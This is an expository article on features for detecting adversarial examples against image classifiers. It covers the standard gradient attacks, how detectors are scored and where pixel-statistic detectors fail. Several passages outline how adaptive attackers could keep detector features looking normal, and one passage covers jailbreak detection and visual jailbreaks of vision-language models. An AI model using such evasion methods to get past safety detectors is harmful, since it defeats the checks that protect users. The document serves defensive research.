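# Features for detecting adversarial examples

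## Adversarial examples, detectors and how detection is scored

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a trained model gets it wrong. In the textbook case, the input is a photograph and the model is an image classifier, a neural network that assigns each picture to one of a fixed list of classes. The attacker changes the pixel values so little that a person would hardly notice, and the network, which had labelled the original correctly, puts the altered picture in another class, often with high confidence. Szegedy and colleagues first noticed the effect in image classification, according to *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016). Researchers have since built similar inputs for models that process text, recognise speech, read medical scans or screen files for malware.

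A defender has roughly three options: retrain the classifier on adversarial examples, try to remove any adversarial changes from each input before classifying it, or leave the classifier alone and add a detector that rejects suspicious inputs. In *A Few Large Shifts*, Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025) give the usual reasons for choosing detection, which are that it avoids retraining, its sensitivity can be adjusted, and it can be added to a classifier that has already been hardened against attack. The classifier under attack is called the target classifier, and an input that no attacker has altered is called a clean input. A detector computes one or more numbers, called features, from each input or from inside the target classifier as it processes that input, and raises an alarm when they look abnormal.

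### The perturbation budget

Large enough changes turn any picture into any other, so the definition needs a limit. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, state it this way. Let $x$ be a clean input that the classifier correctly assigns to class $c$, and let $g_k(z)$ be the score that the classifier gives class $k$ on input $z$. Then $z$ is an adversarial example for $x$ if

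$$\arg\max_k g_k(z) \neq c, \qquad d(x,z) \leq \varepsilon, \qquad z \in \mathcal{D},$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of valid inputs (for images, pixel values between 0 and 1) and $d$ is some measure of distance. The difference $\delta = z - x$ is the perturbation, and $\varepsilon$ is the perturbation budget.

The choice of distance affects which changes a detector must recognize. The $L_\infty$ distance is the largest change to any single value, $L_2$ is ordinary Euclidean distance, and $L_0$ counts the pixels that differ. Under an $L_\infty$ budget of 8/255, a pixel value of 120 on the 0–255 scale may end up anywhere between 112 and 128, and every value in the image may move that far at once. An attacker working under $L_0$ might instead turn a handful of pixels from black to white and leave the rest unchanged. A feature that responds to faint changes across the whole image may not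 respond to large changes in a few pixels. Carlini and Wagner point out that none of these distances perfectly measures how similar two images look to a person, but earlier work had found them reasonable approximations, and most of the literature uses one of them.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, use a linear model to explain how changes of this size can overturn a decision. In their model, a score is a weighted sum of $n$ pixel values, and the weights have average size $m$. If the attacker moves every value by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, the score changes by $\varepsilon m n$. This change grows with the number of values, even though each value still moves by only $\varepsilon$. For a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, which has 3,072 values, the score moves by about 9.6 when $\varepsilon = 8/255$ and the weights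 have size 0.1. Random noise of the same size, with each sign equally likely, mostly cancels out and typically moves the score by about 0.17, some 55 times less.

That ratio is a good reason to think detection is possible. A perturbation can be as faint as sensor noise and still have an effect inside the network that noise of the same size almost never has.

### The standard attacks

The same paper introduced the simplest attack in common use, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

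$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

Here $L$ is the loss, which grows as the output of the model with parameters $\theta$ gets further from the correct label $y$. The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives the direction in which a small change to each pixel raises the loss, and the attacker takes a single step of size $\varepsilon$ in that direction. Goodfellow and colleagues used this attack with $\varepsilon = 0.25$ to raise a simple classifier's error rate to 99.9% on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, a convolutional network mislabelled 87.15% of the attacked images and gave its wrong labels an average probability of 96.6%, so low confidence is not a dependable sign of an attack.

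Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the FGSM step many times with a smaller step size, and after each step pulls the result back inside the budget. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) started PGD from up to 100,000 random points within the budget for a single image and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They took this as evidence that no attacker who relies on gradients alone would do much better.

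The Carlini–Wagner attack turns the problem round. It has no fixed budget to spend and looks for the smallest perturbation that works, by minimising

$$\|\delta\| + c \cdot g(x + \delta),$$

where $g$ falls as the logit of the attacker's chosen class overtakes the other logits (the scores that the classifier computes before it converts them to probabilities), and a search sets the constant $c$. The result tends to lie only just across the border between two classes, which leaves a detector little to measure. An attacker can also demand a wider margin over the other classes, at the price of a larger perturbation. Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models*, a review that also tests eight detectors side by side, list this high-confidence version among the attacks that people have used specifically to fool detectors.

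*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) assumes an attacker who can only submit images and read the class scores. The attacker changes a randomly placed square patch, keeps the change only if the scores move towards a misclassification, and repeats with smaller squares, always staying within $\varepsilon$. Because the attack doesn't use gradients, it still succeeds against defences that only make the gradient useless.

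AutoAttack combines four attacks with fixed settings: two versions of PGD that set the step size automatically, a minimum-perturbation attack called FAB, and Square. Croce and Hein built it because PGD, as usually run, could fail when the step size was badly chosen or the gradient of the loss vanished, making weak defences look strong. They tested more than 50 models from 35 papers and measured lower accuracy than the papers had reported in all but two cases. For 13 of the models, it was lower by more than ten percentage points. They proposed AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences.

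Two papers can both report results "against PGD" but have used attacks of quite different strength, because implementations of the same attack vary. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) scored implementations by how close they came, across a range of budgets, to the best result that any tested attack had achieved. On CIFAR-10, the self-tuning PGD from AutoAttack scored 90.9% in one code library and 26% in another. Small details such as the number of restarts or the choice of loss often explain such gaps.

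### What a detector consists of

A detector has two parts, a feature extractor and a decision rule. The feature extractor turns an input into one or more numbers. It may work on the pixels, the activations (the outputs of the units inside the target classifier), the logits, or how any of these respond when the input is altered again. The decision rule uses these numbers to decide whether to flag the input. With a single score $s(x)$, the rule usually flags $x$ if $s(x) > \tau$, where the threshold $\tau$ is chosen so that only a small, agreed share of clean inputs is flagged. With several features, the rule may itself be a small trained classifier.

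A useful feature is one that the attack shifts by much more than it varies without an attack. Clean inputs differ from one another, so a photograph of a frog in grass gives different activations from one of a white lorry. People also crop, resize, compress and re-photograph images for innocent reasons, and each of these changes moves the feature. The ratio $\Delta/\sigma$ largely determines how well the feature can work, where $\Delta$ is the average shift in the score that the attack causes and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the score over clean inputs, including innocently altered ones. This holds at least when the scores roughly follow a bell curve of the same width with and without the attack.

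The detector never sees the clean original. If an attack raises a feature by exactly 2 on every image, the effect looks strong when each image is compared with its attacked copy. But if the feature has a standard deviation of 10 across clean images, the shift is only 0.2 standard deviations, and a detector that flags 5% of clean images will catch about 7% of the attacked ones.

Image changes that involve no attacker harm detection in a similar way. Suppose a score has a standard deviation of 1 on the images in the developer's test set, and 5% of those images exceed the threshold, which is 1.645 standard deviations above the mean. If users' cropping and compression raise the standard deviation to 2 without changing the mean, about 20% of clean images will exceed the same threshold.

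Yun and colleagues measured this kind of contrast directly by comparing clean images with altered versions and tracking how much the difference between the two grew from each layer of the network to the next. They used harmless alterations to estimate a bound on this growth for every layer. Random crops, flips and noise exceeded the bound in at least one layer in 3.57% of cases, on average over 12 combinations of dataset and model. For the attacks FGSM, PGD, Carlini–Wagner and AutoAttack, the figure was 87.51%. The first figure is low partly because harmless alterations set the bound, but the gap is still very wide. A detector in use cannot make these paired comparisons, so Yun and colleagues designed separate scores that need only the one input.

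### True positives, false positives and AUROC

At a given threshold, a detector's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of adversarial examples that it flags, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of clean inputs that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both. To avoid committing to a threshold, many papers report the AUROC, the area under the curve that plots TPR against FPR. *Integrity Detection and Characterization of Malicious Injections in RAVEN II* (2026), a study of tampered signals in a surgical robot, explains the AUROC as the probability that a randomly drawn attacked item gets a higher score than a randomly drawn clean one. It is 0.5 for a detector that guesses at random and 1 for one that separates the two groups perfectly.

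A detector can have a high AUROC and still miss many attacks at a low FPR. Suppose clean scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the attack shifts the whole distribution up by 2. The difference between a random attacked score and a random clean one then has mean 2 and standard deviation $\sqrt{2}$, so it is positive with probability $\Phi(2/\sqrt{2}) \approx 0.92$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. This probability is the AUROC. Holding the FPR at 5% requires a threshold of 1.645, and only about 64% of the attacked scores lie above it. At an FPR of 1%, the threshold rises to 2.33 and the detector catches 37%.

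| Shift, in standard deviations | AUROC | TPR at 5% FPR | TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.76 | 26% | 9% |
| 2 | 0.92 | 64% | 37% |
| 3 | 0.98 | 91% | 75% |
| 4 | 0.998 | 99% | 95% |

Between the second row and the last, the AUROC rises by less than 0.08, while the TPR at 1% FPR rises from 37% to 95%. The AUROC averages the TPR over every possible FPR, including rates such as 60% that are too high for practical use.

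Real scores need not follow bell curves, and when they don't, the gap between AUROC and TPR at a low FPR can be much larger. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a chat model to produce what it would normally refuse. Jailbreak detectors are scored the same way as detectors of perturbed images. Against one family of attacks on Llama-2, a detector had an AUROC of 0.942 but a TPR of 11.4% at a nominal 5% FPR. Two bell curves of equal width with that AUROC would have given a TPR of about 72%.

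A detector can have a high AUROC and still miss most attacks if their scores fall just below the threshold. For example, if every attacked prompt scores at the 94th percentile of the clean prompts, the AUROC is 0.94, but a threshold at the 95th percentile detects none of them. Something close to this happened here, as the TPR rose from 11.4% to 100% when the measured FPR rose from 5.4% to 7.6%.

The AUROC is still useful because one can use it to compare features without choosing a threshold. The surgical-robot study uses it for this reason, but warns that it is "not a deployment figure". *GraphRectify* (2026), on moving a detector from one network to another, also treats it as the primary metric. Papers that report the TPR at a fixed FPR choose different FPRs. *RTD-Guard* (2026), on altered text, uses 10%, while Tehabsim and colleagues use 5% and 1% and consider the 1% figure the one that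 matters in deployment. With a shift of 2, the same detector would have a TPR of 76% at 10% FPR, 64% at 5% and 37% at 1%, so a TPR means very little without its FPR.

### Base rates

Even a good TPR and a modest FPR may produce mostly false alarms, because attacks are rare. Let $\pi$ be the share of inputs that are adversarial. The share of alarms that are true is

$$\frac{\pi \cdot \mathrm{TPR}}{\pi \cdot \mathrm{TPR} + (1-\pi)\cdot \mathrm{FPR}}.$$

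Suppose 1 input in 1,000 is adversarial and the detector has a TPR of 95% and an FPR of 5%. Out of a million inputs, 1,000 are adversarial and the detector flags 950 of them. It also flags 5% of the 999,000 clean inputs, or 49,950, so fewer than 2% of the alarms are true. For about half the alarms to be true at the same TPR, the FPR would have to fall to roughly 0.1%. Few papers on adversarial examples report results at that rate.

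The harm from false alarms depends on what an alarm triggers. A 5% FPR may be tolerable if a flagged photograph only goes to a slower, more careful classifier, but not if an alarm halts an operation. The monitor in the surgical-robot study judges 227-millisecond windows, or about 15,850 per hour of surgery. A 5% FPR would mean nearly 800 false alarms an hour, and even 1% would mean about 160.

### Which attacks count, and what the attacker knows

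A detection rate also depends on which altered inputs are counted. An attack fails, and does no harm, if the target classifier still labels the altered image correctly. Aldahdooh and colleagues therefore count only successful adversarial examples. Including failed attacks could raise or lower the rate, depending on whether the feature responds to the alteration or to the wrong label it causes.

Some developers train the decision rule on adversarial examples as well as clean inputs. Attacks used in training are called seen, and all others are unseen. A detector can score much lower on unseen attacks. In a comparison by Yun and colleagues on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, an older detector called LID reached an AUROC of 0.98 against PGD when PGD was among its training attacks and 0.53, barely above chance, when it was not. On CIFAR-10, the AUROC of another trained detector, LNG,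 likewise fell from 0.91 to 0.63.

The drop is sometimes negligible. In *NCCR* (2025), a detector trained only on FGSM examples scored 0.993 against PGD, practically the same as one trained on PGD itself (0.997). A detector trained on JSMA, an attack that alters a few pixels heavily, scored 0.913 against PGD. FGSM and PGD follow the same gradient under the same kind of budget, so PGD was not very different from what the FGSM-trained detector had already seen. Results on unseen attacks are better evidence that a detector generalises when those attacks differ more from the training ones.

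Other developers fit their detectors only on clean data and flag any input whose score falls outside the normal range. Every attack is then formally unseen, and there is no list of training attacks to go out of date. But someone has usually still looked at attacks when choosing what to measure, as Yun and colleagues did with their paired images. Detectors fitted this way can also perform better against some attacks than others. Yun and colleagues' combined score, fitted without adversarial examples, reached 0.999 against FGSM on CIFAR-10 and 0.960 against Square.

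All the detection rates so far assume an attacker who is unaware of the detector and so does nothing to keep its features looking normal, as an adaptive attacker would. The unaware attacker may still know the target classifier completely, including its weights and gradients (a white-box attack), or may only be able to send it queries (a black-box attack). Knowledge of the detector is separate from knowledge of the classifier, and in their review Aldahdooh and colleagues divide it into three levels: zero knowledge; limited knowledge, where the attacker knows what kind of features the detector uses but must guess its exact form; and perfect knowledge. The labels vary between papers. Yun and colleagues use "limited knowledge" for an attacker with full access to the classifier and no knowledge of the detector, which the review would call zero knowledge.

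An adaptive attacker has to fool the classifier and evade the detector with the same input, which system robust accuracy captures better than the TPR alone. To calculate it, an attack is run on every input that the classifier labels correctly, and system robust accuracy is the share that do not end up both misclassified and unflagged. If an attacker fools the classifier on 900 of 1,000 such images and the detector flags 720 of those, 180 get through. The TPR on successful attacks is 80% and the system robust accuracy is 82%. If a weaker attacker fools the classifier on only 300 and the detector flags 240 of those, the TPR is still 80% but the system robust accuracy rises to 94%. The measure therefore depends heavily on the strength of the attack. Like the TPR, it also needs to be reported with an FPR, because a detector that flagged every input would score 100%. Yun and colleagues accordingly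 report system robust accuracy at a series of false positive rates from 5% to 50%.

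## Features measured on the image itself

The simplest features are statistics computed on the pixel values, such as how much neighbouring values differ. Computing them doesn't require the target classifier, so the same detector can protect several classifiers, including ones whose inner workings the defender can't see. However, the detector uses only part of the evidence, because these features reflect the pixel changes but not the wrong label that the changes cause.

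### Why pixel statistics can reveal an attack

Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar values, since most neighbours show the same surface. An attack need not preserve this similarity. FGSM moves each pixel up or down according to the sign of the gradient at that pixel, and the sign often flips from one pixel to the next.

Suppose an attacker alternately adds and subtracts 4 along a row of pixels. A flat row of 120, 120, 120, 120, 120 becomes 124, 116, 124, 116, 124, and every difference between neighbours rises from 0 to 8. A steep row of 20, 60, 100, 140, 180 becomes 24, 56, 104, 136, 184. Its differences change from 40 each to 32, 48, 32, 48, so their average is still 40.

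Squaring the differences helps a little. The attack adds 64 to the average squared difference in both rows, raising it from 0 to 64 in the flat row and from 1,600 to 1,664 in the steep one. In the steep row this is only a 4% increase, far less than the variation between clean photographs. Most of the features below measure where clean images have little energy, so that the attacker's small addition is easier to detect.

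### Gradient energy as a single score

Corbino (2026), in *A Mimetic Detector for Adversarial Image Perturbations*, turns the squared differences into a detector that needs no training. The score is

$$T(x) = \frac{(Gu)^\top P\,(Gu)}{\sum_{i,j} x_{ij}^2},$$

where $x$ is the image in greyscale, $u$ is the same image with its border pixels repeated once around the edge, $G$ computes differences between nearby pixels, and $P$ is a diagonal matrix of weights. The numerator is the gradient energy, a refined version of the sum of squared differences above. The denominator cancels overall brightness, so multiplying every pixel by the same factor leaves $T$ unchanged. The difference formulas in $G$ are "mimetic", which means that they preserve certain identities of calculus on a pixel grid, and they come in orders $k$ from 2 to 8, with higher orders drawing on more neighbours. The defender sets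 the threshold from clean images alone.

Corbino measured $T$ on one photograph of peppers. The attacks targeted SqueezeNet, a small image classifier, and could change each pixel by at most 16/255. FGSM changed the label from bell pepper to doormat, and PGD changed it to maraca with almost full confidence. At order 2, $T$ was 0.0229 for the clean image, 0.0937 after FGSM (4.09 times the clean value) and 0.0445 after PGD (1.94 times). At order 8, the ratios rose to 5.05 and 2.23. Corbino also added a smooth wave pattern with the same maximum change per pixel, and $T$ stayed within 1% of its clean value.

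These ratios can't be converted into a detection rate, because a single photograph shows how much an attack shifts $T$, but not how much $T$ varies among clean photographs. The perturbation budget of 16/255 is also large. A perturbation's gradient energy grows with the square of its size, so at half the strength (8/255), the same patterns would multiply $T$ by only about 1.8 for FGSM and 1.2 for PGD. The values of $T$ for ordinary photographs of different subjects could easily differ by more than that.

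Corbino cautions that an attacker who knows about $T$ could keep it near its clean value while looking for a misclassification, though the attack would succeed less often or need a larger budget. PGD already fooled the classifier more convincingly than FGSM while adding less gradient energy, which suggests that such an attack is possible.

### Fourier and principal-component features

A Fourier transform splits an image into waves of different frequencies and gives each one a magnitude (its strength) and a phase (its position). In a flat row of 32 pixels, the alternating ±4 pattern is a single wave at the highest frequency the grid can hold. It raises the magnitude at that frequency from 0 to 128 and changes no other magnitude. Many small pixel changes that look like noise can add up in this way to one large change in the spectrum.

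*SpectralDefense* (Harder, Pfreundt and colleagues, 2021) feeds all 3,072 Fourier magnitudes of a CIFAR-10 image to logistic regression, which compares a weighted sum of them with a threshold. Each attack had its own detector, trained on four-fifths of about 8,000 pairs of clean and attacked images and tested on the rest. The AUROC was 0.997 against FGSM and 0.979 against PGD, both with a budget of 0.03 (just under 8/255). It was 0.561 against Carlini–Wagner and 0.609 against DeepFool, which steps towards the nearest class boundary and stops once it has crossed. Using the phases did not help detect any of the attacks.

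Harder and colleagues attribute the two failures to the fact that these attacks are designed to make the perturbation as small as possible. FGSM and PGD usually use most of the allowed perturbation even when less would work, so they leave larger traces. Harder and colleagues had to use features from inside the network to detect the other two attacks.

Principal components offer another way to find directions in which clean images hardly vary. They are computed from a collection of images and ranked by how much the images differ along each one. The first components capture broad patterns such as overall brightness, and the last ones capture combinations of pixels that scarcely occur in clean images. Let $\lambda_i$ be the variance of clean images along component $i$, and let $\Delta p_i$ be the change that an attack causes along it. If this change is uncorrelated with the image itself, the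 variance of attacked images is at most

$$\lambda_i + \mathbb{E}[\Delta p_i^2].$$

Suppose that $\mathbb{E}[\Delta p_i^2]$ is 0.001 for two components. If clean images have a variance of 100 along the first and 0.0001 along the second, the attack adds 0.001% to the first variance but may multiply the second by 11. *Attack-Agnostic Adversarial Detection* (2022) derives the bound and compares 1,000 clean images with 1,000 attacked ones. The two groups overlapped completely on the leading components and separated clearly on the last ones, where attacks also came much closer to the bound than random noise did.

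Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images*, had built a detector on the same idea. They divided each coefficient by its standard deviation over the training images, to give all coefficients equal weight, and used the variance of an image's last coefficients (about 85 of the 784 on MNIST) as their only score. The AUROC was 1.00 against single-step attacks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet (64-by-64-pixel photographs in 200 classes). Against an attack that took many small steps, it was 1.00 on MNIST, 0.928 on CIFAR-10 and 0.924 on Tiny-ImageNet.

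On MNIST, every adversarial example made with a single-step attack scored more than ten billion standard deviations above the clean mean, largely because of the dataset. The corners of MNIST images are almost always pure black, so clean images have almost no variance along the last principal components. Harmless noise, such as a speck of dust on the scanner, might therefore be flagged too.

### Steganalysis and natural scene statistics

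Steganography hides a message in a picture by changing pixel values slightly, and steganalysis looks for the traces this leaves. Goodfellow and colleagues had likened adversarial examples to accidental steganography. *Detection based Defense against Adversarial Examples from the Steganalysis Point of View* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) builds on this comparison by applying existing steganalysis features to attacked images.

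The smaller of their two sets, SPAM, works on differences between neighbouring pixels:

1. Compute the differences along each row, each column and both diagonals, in both directions.
2. Keep only differences from −3 to 3, which leaves seven possible values.
3. For every run of three successive differences, estimate the probability of the third given the first two. This gives 7 × 7 × 7 = 343 numbers for each direction.
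4. Average the horizontal and vertical tables into one and the diagonal tables into another, for a total of 686 features.

In the flat row from the earlier example, all the differences are 0 before the attack and either 8 or −8 after it, so they then fall outside the table. In the steep row, the differences are outside the table both before and after the attack. SPAM's evidence therefore comes almost entirely from the smooth parts of an image.

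SPAM also needs large images. One colour channel of a 32-by-32 image contains 928 horizontal runs of three differences, fewer than three for each of the 343 cells, while a 224-by-224 image contains 49,504. Liu and colleagues say this is why their method does not work very well on MNIST or CIFAR-10. They tested it on 40,000 ImageNet photographs, training and testing each detector on the same attack. SPAM correctly classified about 95% of clean images and 94% of attacked images against FGSM with a budget of 2/255, but 70% and 68% against Carlini–Wagner.

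A much larger set, the Spatial Rich Model with 34,671 features, raised these last two figures to 88% and 91%. Liu and colleagues reached 92% and 93% by giving more weight to the pixels that an attacker would probably change. To find those pixels, they had to run the Carlini–Wagner attack on each image once for each of 100 target classes, which takes a lot of computation and requires access to the classifier. They also argued that an attacker could not directly target their detector because it isn't a neural network, a claim discussed in a later section on informed attackers.

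Natural scene statistics deal with texture more directly, by measuring each pixel against the contrast around it. The technique comes from research on image quality. Kherchouche, Fezza and Hamidouche (2021), in *Detect and Defense Against Adversarial Examples in Deep Learning*, compute for each pixel $I(i,j)$

$$\hat I(i,j) = \frac{I(i,j)-\mu(i,j)}{\sigma(i,j)+c},$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the weighted mean and standard deviation in the surrounding 7-by-7 window and $c$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. In a clean photograph, the normalised values roughly follow a bell curve. An attack alters its shape. If a smooth patch contains only faint sensor noise and the attacker adds the ±4 pattern, the pattern dominates both the numerator and $\sigma$, and the normalised values bunch around +1 and −1.

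Kherchouche and colleagues fit a curve proportional to $e^{-(|x|/\alpha)^\beta}$ to the distribution of the image's normalised values, where $\alpha$ sets the width and $\beta$ sets the shape. The ordinary bell curve has $\beta = 2$, and a larger $\beta$ gives a flatter top and steeper sides. The fit gives two features, $\beta$ and the variance. The researchers then multiply each normalised value by its neighbour in each of four directions and fit an asymmetric version of the curve to each set of products, which gives four more features per direction. All 18 features go to a support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that looks for the widest gap between two groups.

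The detector was trained on 1,000 clean images from each dataset and their PGD versions. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, it detected 100% of the FGSM, PGD and Carlini–Wagner examples, with a false positive rate of about 2%. On Tiny-ImageNet, it detected 98% of the Carlini–Wagner examples, with a false positive rate of 2.3%.

Different attack settings may explain why these Carlini–Wagner results seem to conflict with those of Harder and colleagues and of Liu and colleagues. Both of those groups let the attack stop as soon as the wrong class's logit matched the right one's. Kherchouche and colleagues used confidence settings of 20 and 50, so the wrong class's logit had to exceed the right one's by that amount. This takes a larger perturbation, which is easier to detect in the pixels. It is hard to say how much of the improvement came from the 18 features.

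### FeatureLens

FeatureLens, a detector published in December 2025, combines many of these ideas in a list of 51 numbers. Nine describe the image's frequency content, and 39 describe its gradients, including a histogram of their directions. Two more measure edges and texture. The last is a maximum mean discrepancy, a distance between two sets of samples (explained in the section on activation space). The developers rescaled each feature to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, then trained three kinds of small classifier on the features: an SVM, a neural network with hidden layers of 64 and 32 units, and XGBoost, which sums the outputs of 100 shallow decision trees.

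One study used 6,000 images for each of four attacks, half clean and half adversarial. Three of the attacks were FGSM, PGD and Carlini–Wagner, and the fourth set of images came from DAmageNet, a public collection of ready-made adversarial images. When the training and test images came from the same attack, accuracy ranged from 97.80% (an SVM on FGSM) to 99.85% (XGBoost on PGD).

The developers describe splitting the data in two ways, once as 60% for training, 20% for validation and 20% for testing, and once as an even split. The even split fits the results better, because with 2,000 test images accuracy moves in steps of 0.05 percentage points, and all nine figures for FGSM, PGD and Carlini–Wagner are multiples of 0.05. An accuracy of 99.85% would then mean three mistakes, and 97.80% would mean 44.

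The Carlini–Wagner result is surprising. The table gives each detector's average accuracy on clean and attacked images. Each detector was trained on the attack it was tested on, except that Kherchouche and colleagues trained theirs only on PGD. The FGSM budget was about 8/255 in the first four rows.

| Features and images | FGSM | Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|
| Fourier magnitudes, CIFAR-10 (Harder and colleagues) | 98.1% | 54.7% |
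| SPAM, ImageNet (Liu and colleagues) | 97.1% | 68.7% |
| Spatial Rich Model, ImageNet (Liu and colleagues) | 99.0% | 89.5% |
| Natural scene statistics, CIFAR-10 (Kherchouche and colleagues) | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| FeatureLens with XGBoost | 99.8% | 99.7% |

FeatureLens uses 51 features and had an error rate of about 0.3% on an attack where 34,671 steganalysis features had an error rate of about 10%. The new features may be better, but the attack could also have been run with a wide confidence margin, which probably explains the result in the row above, or the clean and attacked files could have differed in some way unrelated to the attack.

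#### Were clean and attacked files processed alike?

To attack a photograph, a researcher typically loads it, crops and resizes it to the classifier's input size, adds the perturbation, and saves the result. If the clean images in the dataset skip any of the other steps, they will also differ from the attacked ones in sharpness or compression. Frequency and gradient features detect such differences well, so a detector trained on them could reach 99% accuracy by recognising which files had been resized.

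The account of the FeatureLens experiments describes how the developers generated the attacked images but not whether the clean ones were cropped, resized and saved in the same way. This matters more for DAmageNet, because other people produced its images with their own software. *Universal Adversarial Attack on Attention and the Resulting Dataset DAmageNet* (2020) reports that the experiments behind the collection used images cropped at the centre and resized to 224 pixels, whereas original ImageNet photographs come in many sizes. If the clean half of the test consisted of originals, or of originals resized with a different method, the detector could have used those differences to tell clean images from attacked ones.

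The FeatureLens results may still be correct. Running clean images through the whole attack procedure with the perturbation set to zero, and counting how many the detector flags, would show whether it responds to the perturbation or to other processing. This risk was lower for Harder and colleagues because CIFAR-10 images are already the right size and each attacked image in their data was paired with its clean original.

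All 50,000 images in DAmageNet were made by attacking a classifier called VGG19, using a method chosen so that the results would fool other classifiers too. They are therefore not naturally adversarial, though FeatureLens also calls them that. The average change, measured as the root mean square over all pixel values, is 7.23 on the 0–255 scale, close to that of FGSM at a budget of 7/255. *DAmageNet* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2019) describes an earlier edition with 96,020 images and an average change of only about 3.8. A detector's score on "DAmageNet" could therefore depend a good deal on the edition.

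#### Results on other attacks

The developers state that they used DAmageNet only for testing, but they also report detectors trained on it, in both the same-attack and cross-attack tests, and describe a combined training set of 24,000 images drawn from all four attacks. DAmageNet is still a fair test for the detectors trained on a single other attack, as long as their training data contained no images from it.

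The lowest accuracy in the cross-attack tests was 86.17%, from the small neural network trained on Carlini–Wagner and tested on DAmageNet. With the same training and test data, XGBoost reached 89.84% and the SVM 88.79%. An SVM trained on PGD instead reached 97.00% on DAmageNet, so the choice of training attack mattered. Two older detectors that need access to the classifier averaged about 82% to 86% across attacks.

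In the worst case, the AUROC was still 0.992, so the features ranked nearly all attacked images above nearly all clean ones. If the scores of clean and attacked images followed bell curves of equal width, a well-placed threshold would give an accuracy of about 95.5% at that AUROC. Most of the loss in accuracy therefore came from a threshold that suited Carlini–Wagner but not DAmageNet. If almost all the errors were missed attacks, the detector missed more than a quarter of the DAmageNet images. A defender who has never seen the new attack has no obvious way to know that the threshold needs to change.

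The reported averages slightly overstate performance on unseen attacks. The developers count 16 combinations of training and test data in which the attacks differ, but four of these use a mixed test set that includes the attack seen in training.

The developers also tested FeatureLens on visual jailbreaks, which are images altered to make a vision-language model comply with harmful requests. For each perturbation budget, they used 500 clean and 500 altered images and kept a fifth of them for testing. Accuracy was 98.20% with no limit on the perturbation, 94.83% at 64/255, 92.41% at 32/255 and 86.82% at 16/255. The last figure has a standard error of about 2.4 points if it comes from a single test set of 200 images. If the errors were split evenly between clean and altered images, the detector wrongly flagged about 13% of clean images at 16/255, which is twice the budget common in image classification.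 The developers mention both a training split and a pre-trained detector, so it is unclear whether the detector had already trained on jailbreak images.

#### The separability theorem

FeatureLens includes a mathematical argument that clean and adversarial images are linearly separable, meaning that one weighted sum of the features and one threshold could tell them apart. In its first theorem, $\phi(x)$ is the feature list of image $x$, and $x'$ is the attacked version of $x$. The theorem states that the squared distance between $\phi(x)$ and $\phi(x')$ is at least the squared change in high-frequency energy plus the squared change in gradient entropy (how evenly the gradients spread over different values). This holds for any two images, because both quantities are among the features summed in the distance. The theorem sets no minimum on how much an attack must change those quantities.

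The second theorem claims that a linear classifier $f(x) = w^\top\phi(x) + b$ exists that gives $x$ and $x'$ opposite signs, if the shift exceeds the variation within each class. The proof chooses

$$w = \phi(x') - \phi(x), \qquad b = -w^\top\phi(x) - \tfrac{1}{2}\|w\|^2.$$

Substituting these gives $f(x) = -\tfrac12\|w\|^2$ and $f(x') = +\tfrac12\|w\|^2$, so the signs are opposite. But the same construction separates any two distinct points, and $w$ and $b$ depend on the pair, whereas a detector needs one $w$ and one $b$ for all images.

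Suppose a photograph of the sky scores 1 on a gradient feature and a photograph of gravel scores 10, and an attack adds 4 to each. A threshold of 3 separates the clean sky from the attacked sky, and a threshold of 12 does the same for the gravel. No single threshold works for both, because the attacked sky scores only 5 while the clean gravel scores 10.

The condition about variation within the class would rule out this example, but the proof never uses it, and it wouldn't be enough anyway. If all clean images score close to 0 and attacks move some to +1 and others to −1, every shift is far larger than the variation among clean images, yet no single threshold on the score separates clean images from attacked ones. Flagging any score far from 0 would work, but that rule isn't linear. The evidence for FeatureLens is therefore its measured accuracy.

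### Where image features break down

Texture is the most predictable difficulty, because gravel, leaves and woven cloth have high gradient energy even without an attack. A threshold high enough to pass them may also pass an attacked picture of the sky. Normalising by local contrast helps compare regions, but it can't recover a ±4 change from a patch whose pixels already vary by 40.

Compression changes both adversarial and clean images. JPEG divides an image into small blocks, splits each block into frequencies and rounds the results, with coarser rounding for the high frequencies. This may remove part of a faint, rapidly alternating perturbation, which leaves the detector less to find. The attack may still fool the classifier. In the tests behind DAmageNet, JPEG compression and similar clean-up steps generally lowered the classifiers' error rate by only about 5% to 10%. Clean images also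 lose high frequencies, so a threshold set on lightly compressed photographs may be wrong for heavily compressed ones.

Resizing can erase an attack's trace or produce a similar one in a clean image. If software halves an image by averaging neighbouring pixels, each +4 in the alternating pattern cancels a −4 and the pattern vanishes. Random changes of the same size don't cancel completely, but averaging them over blocks of four pixels halves their typical strength. In a clean image, shrinking a gentle gradient from dark to light to half as many pixels doubles each step between neighbours. The squared steps quadruple, so Corbino's $T$ rises fourfold, about as much as it did under FGSM at 16/255. Photographs contain more than gentle gradients, so the usual increase would be smaller, but a defender still has to set the threshold on images with the same size and processing history as those the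 detector will be used on. Corbino tested neither compression nor resizing after the attack.

Smooth perturbations leave little trace in neighbour differences at any size, as the wave pattern in the peppers experiment showed. That pattern was a control, not an attack, so it doesn't prove that a smooth perturbation can fool a classifier. But Harder and colleagues cite earlier work that found adversarial examples in both low and high frequencies.

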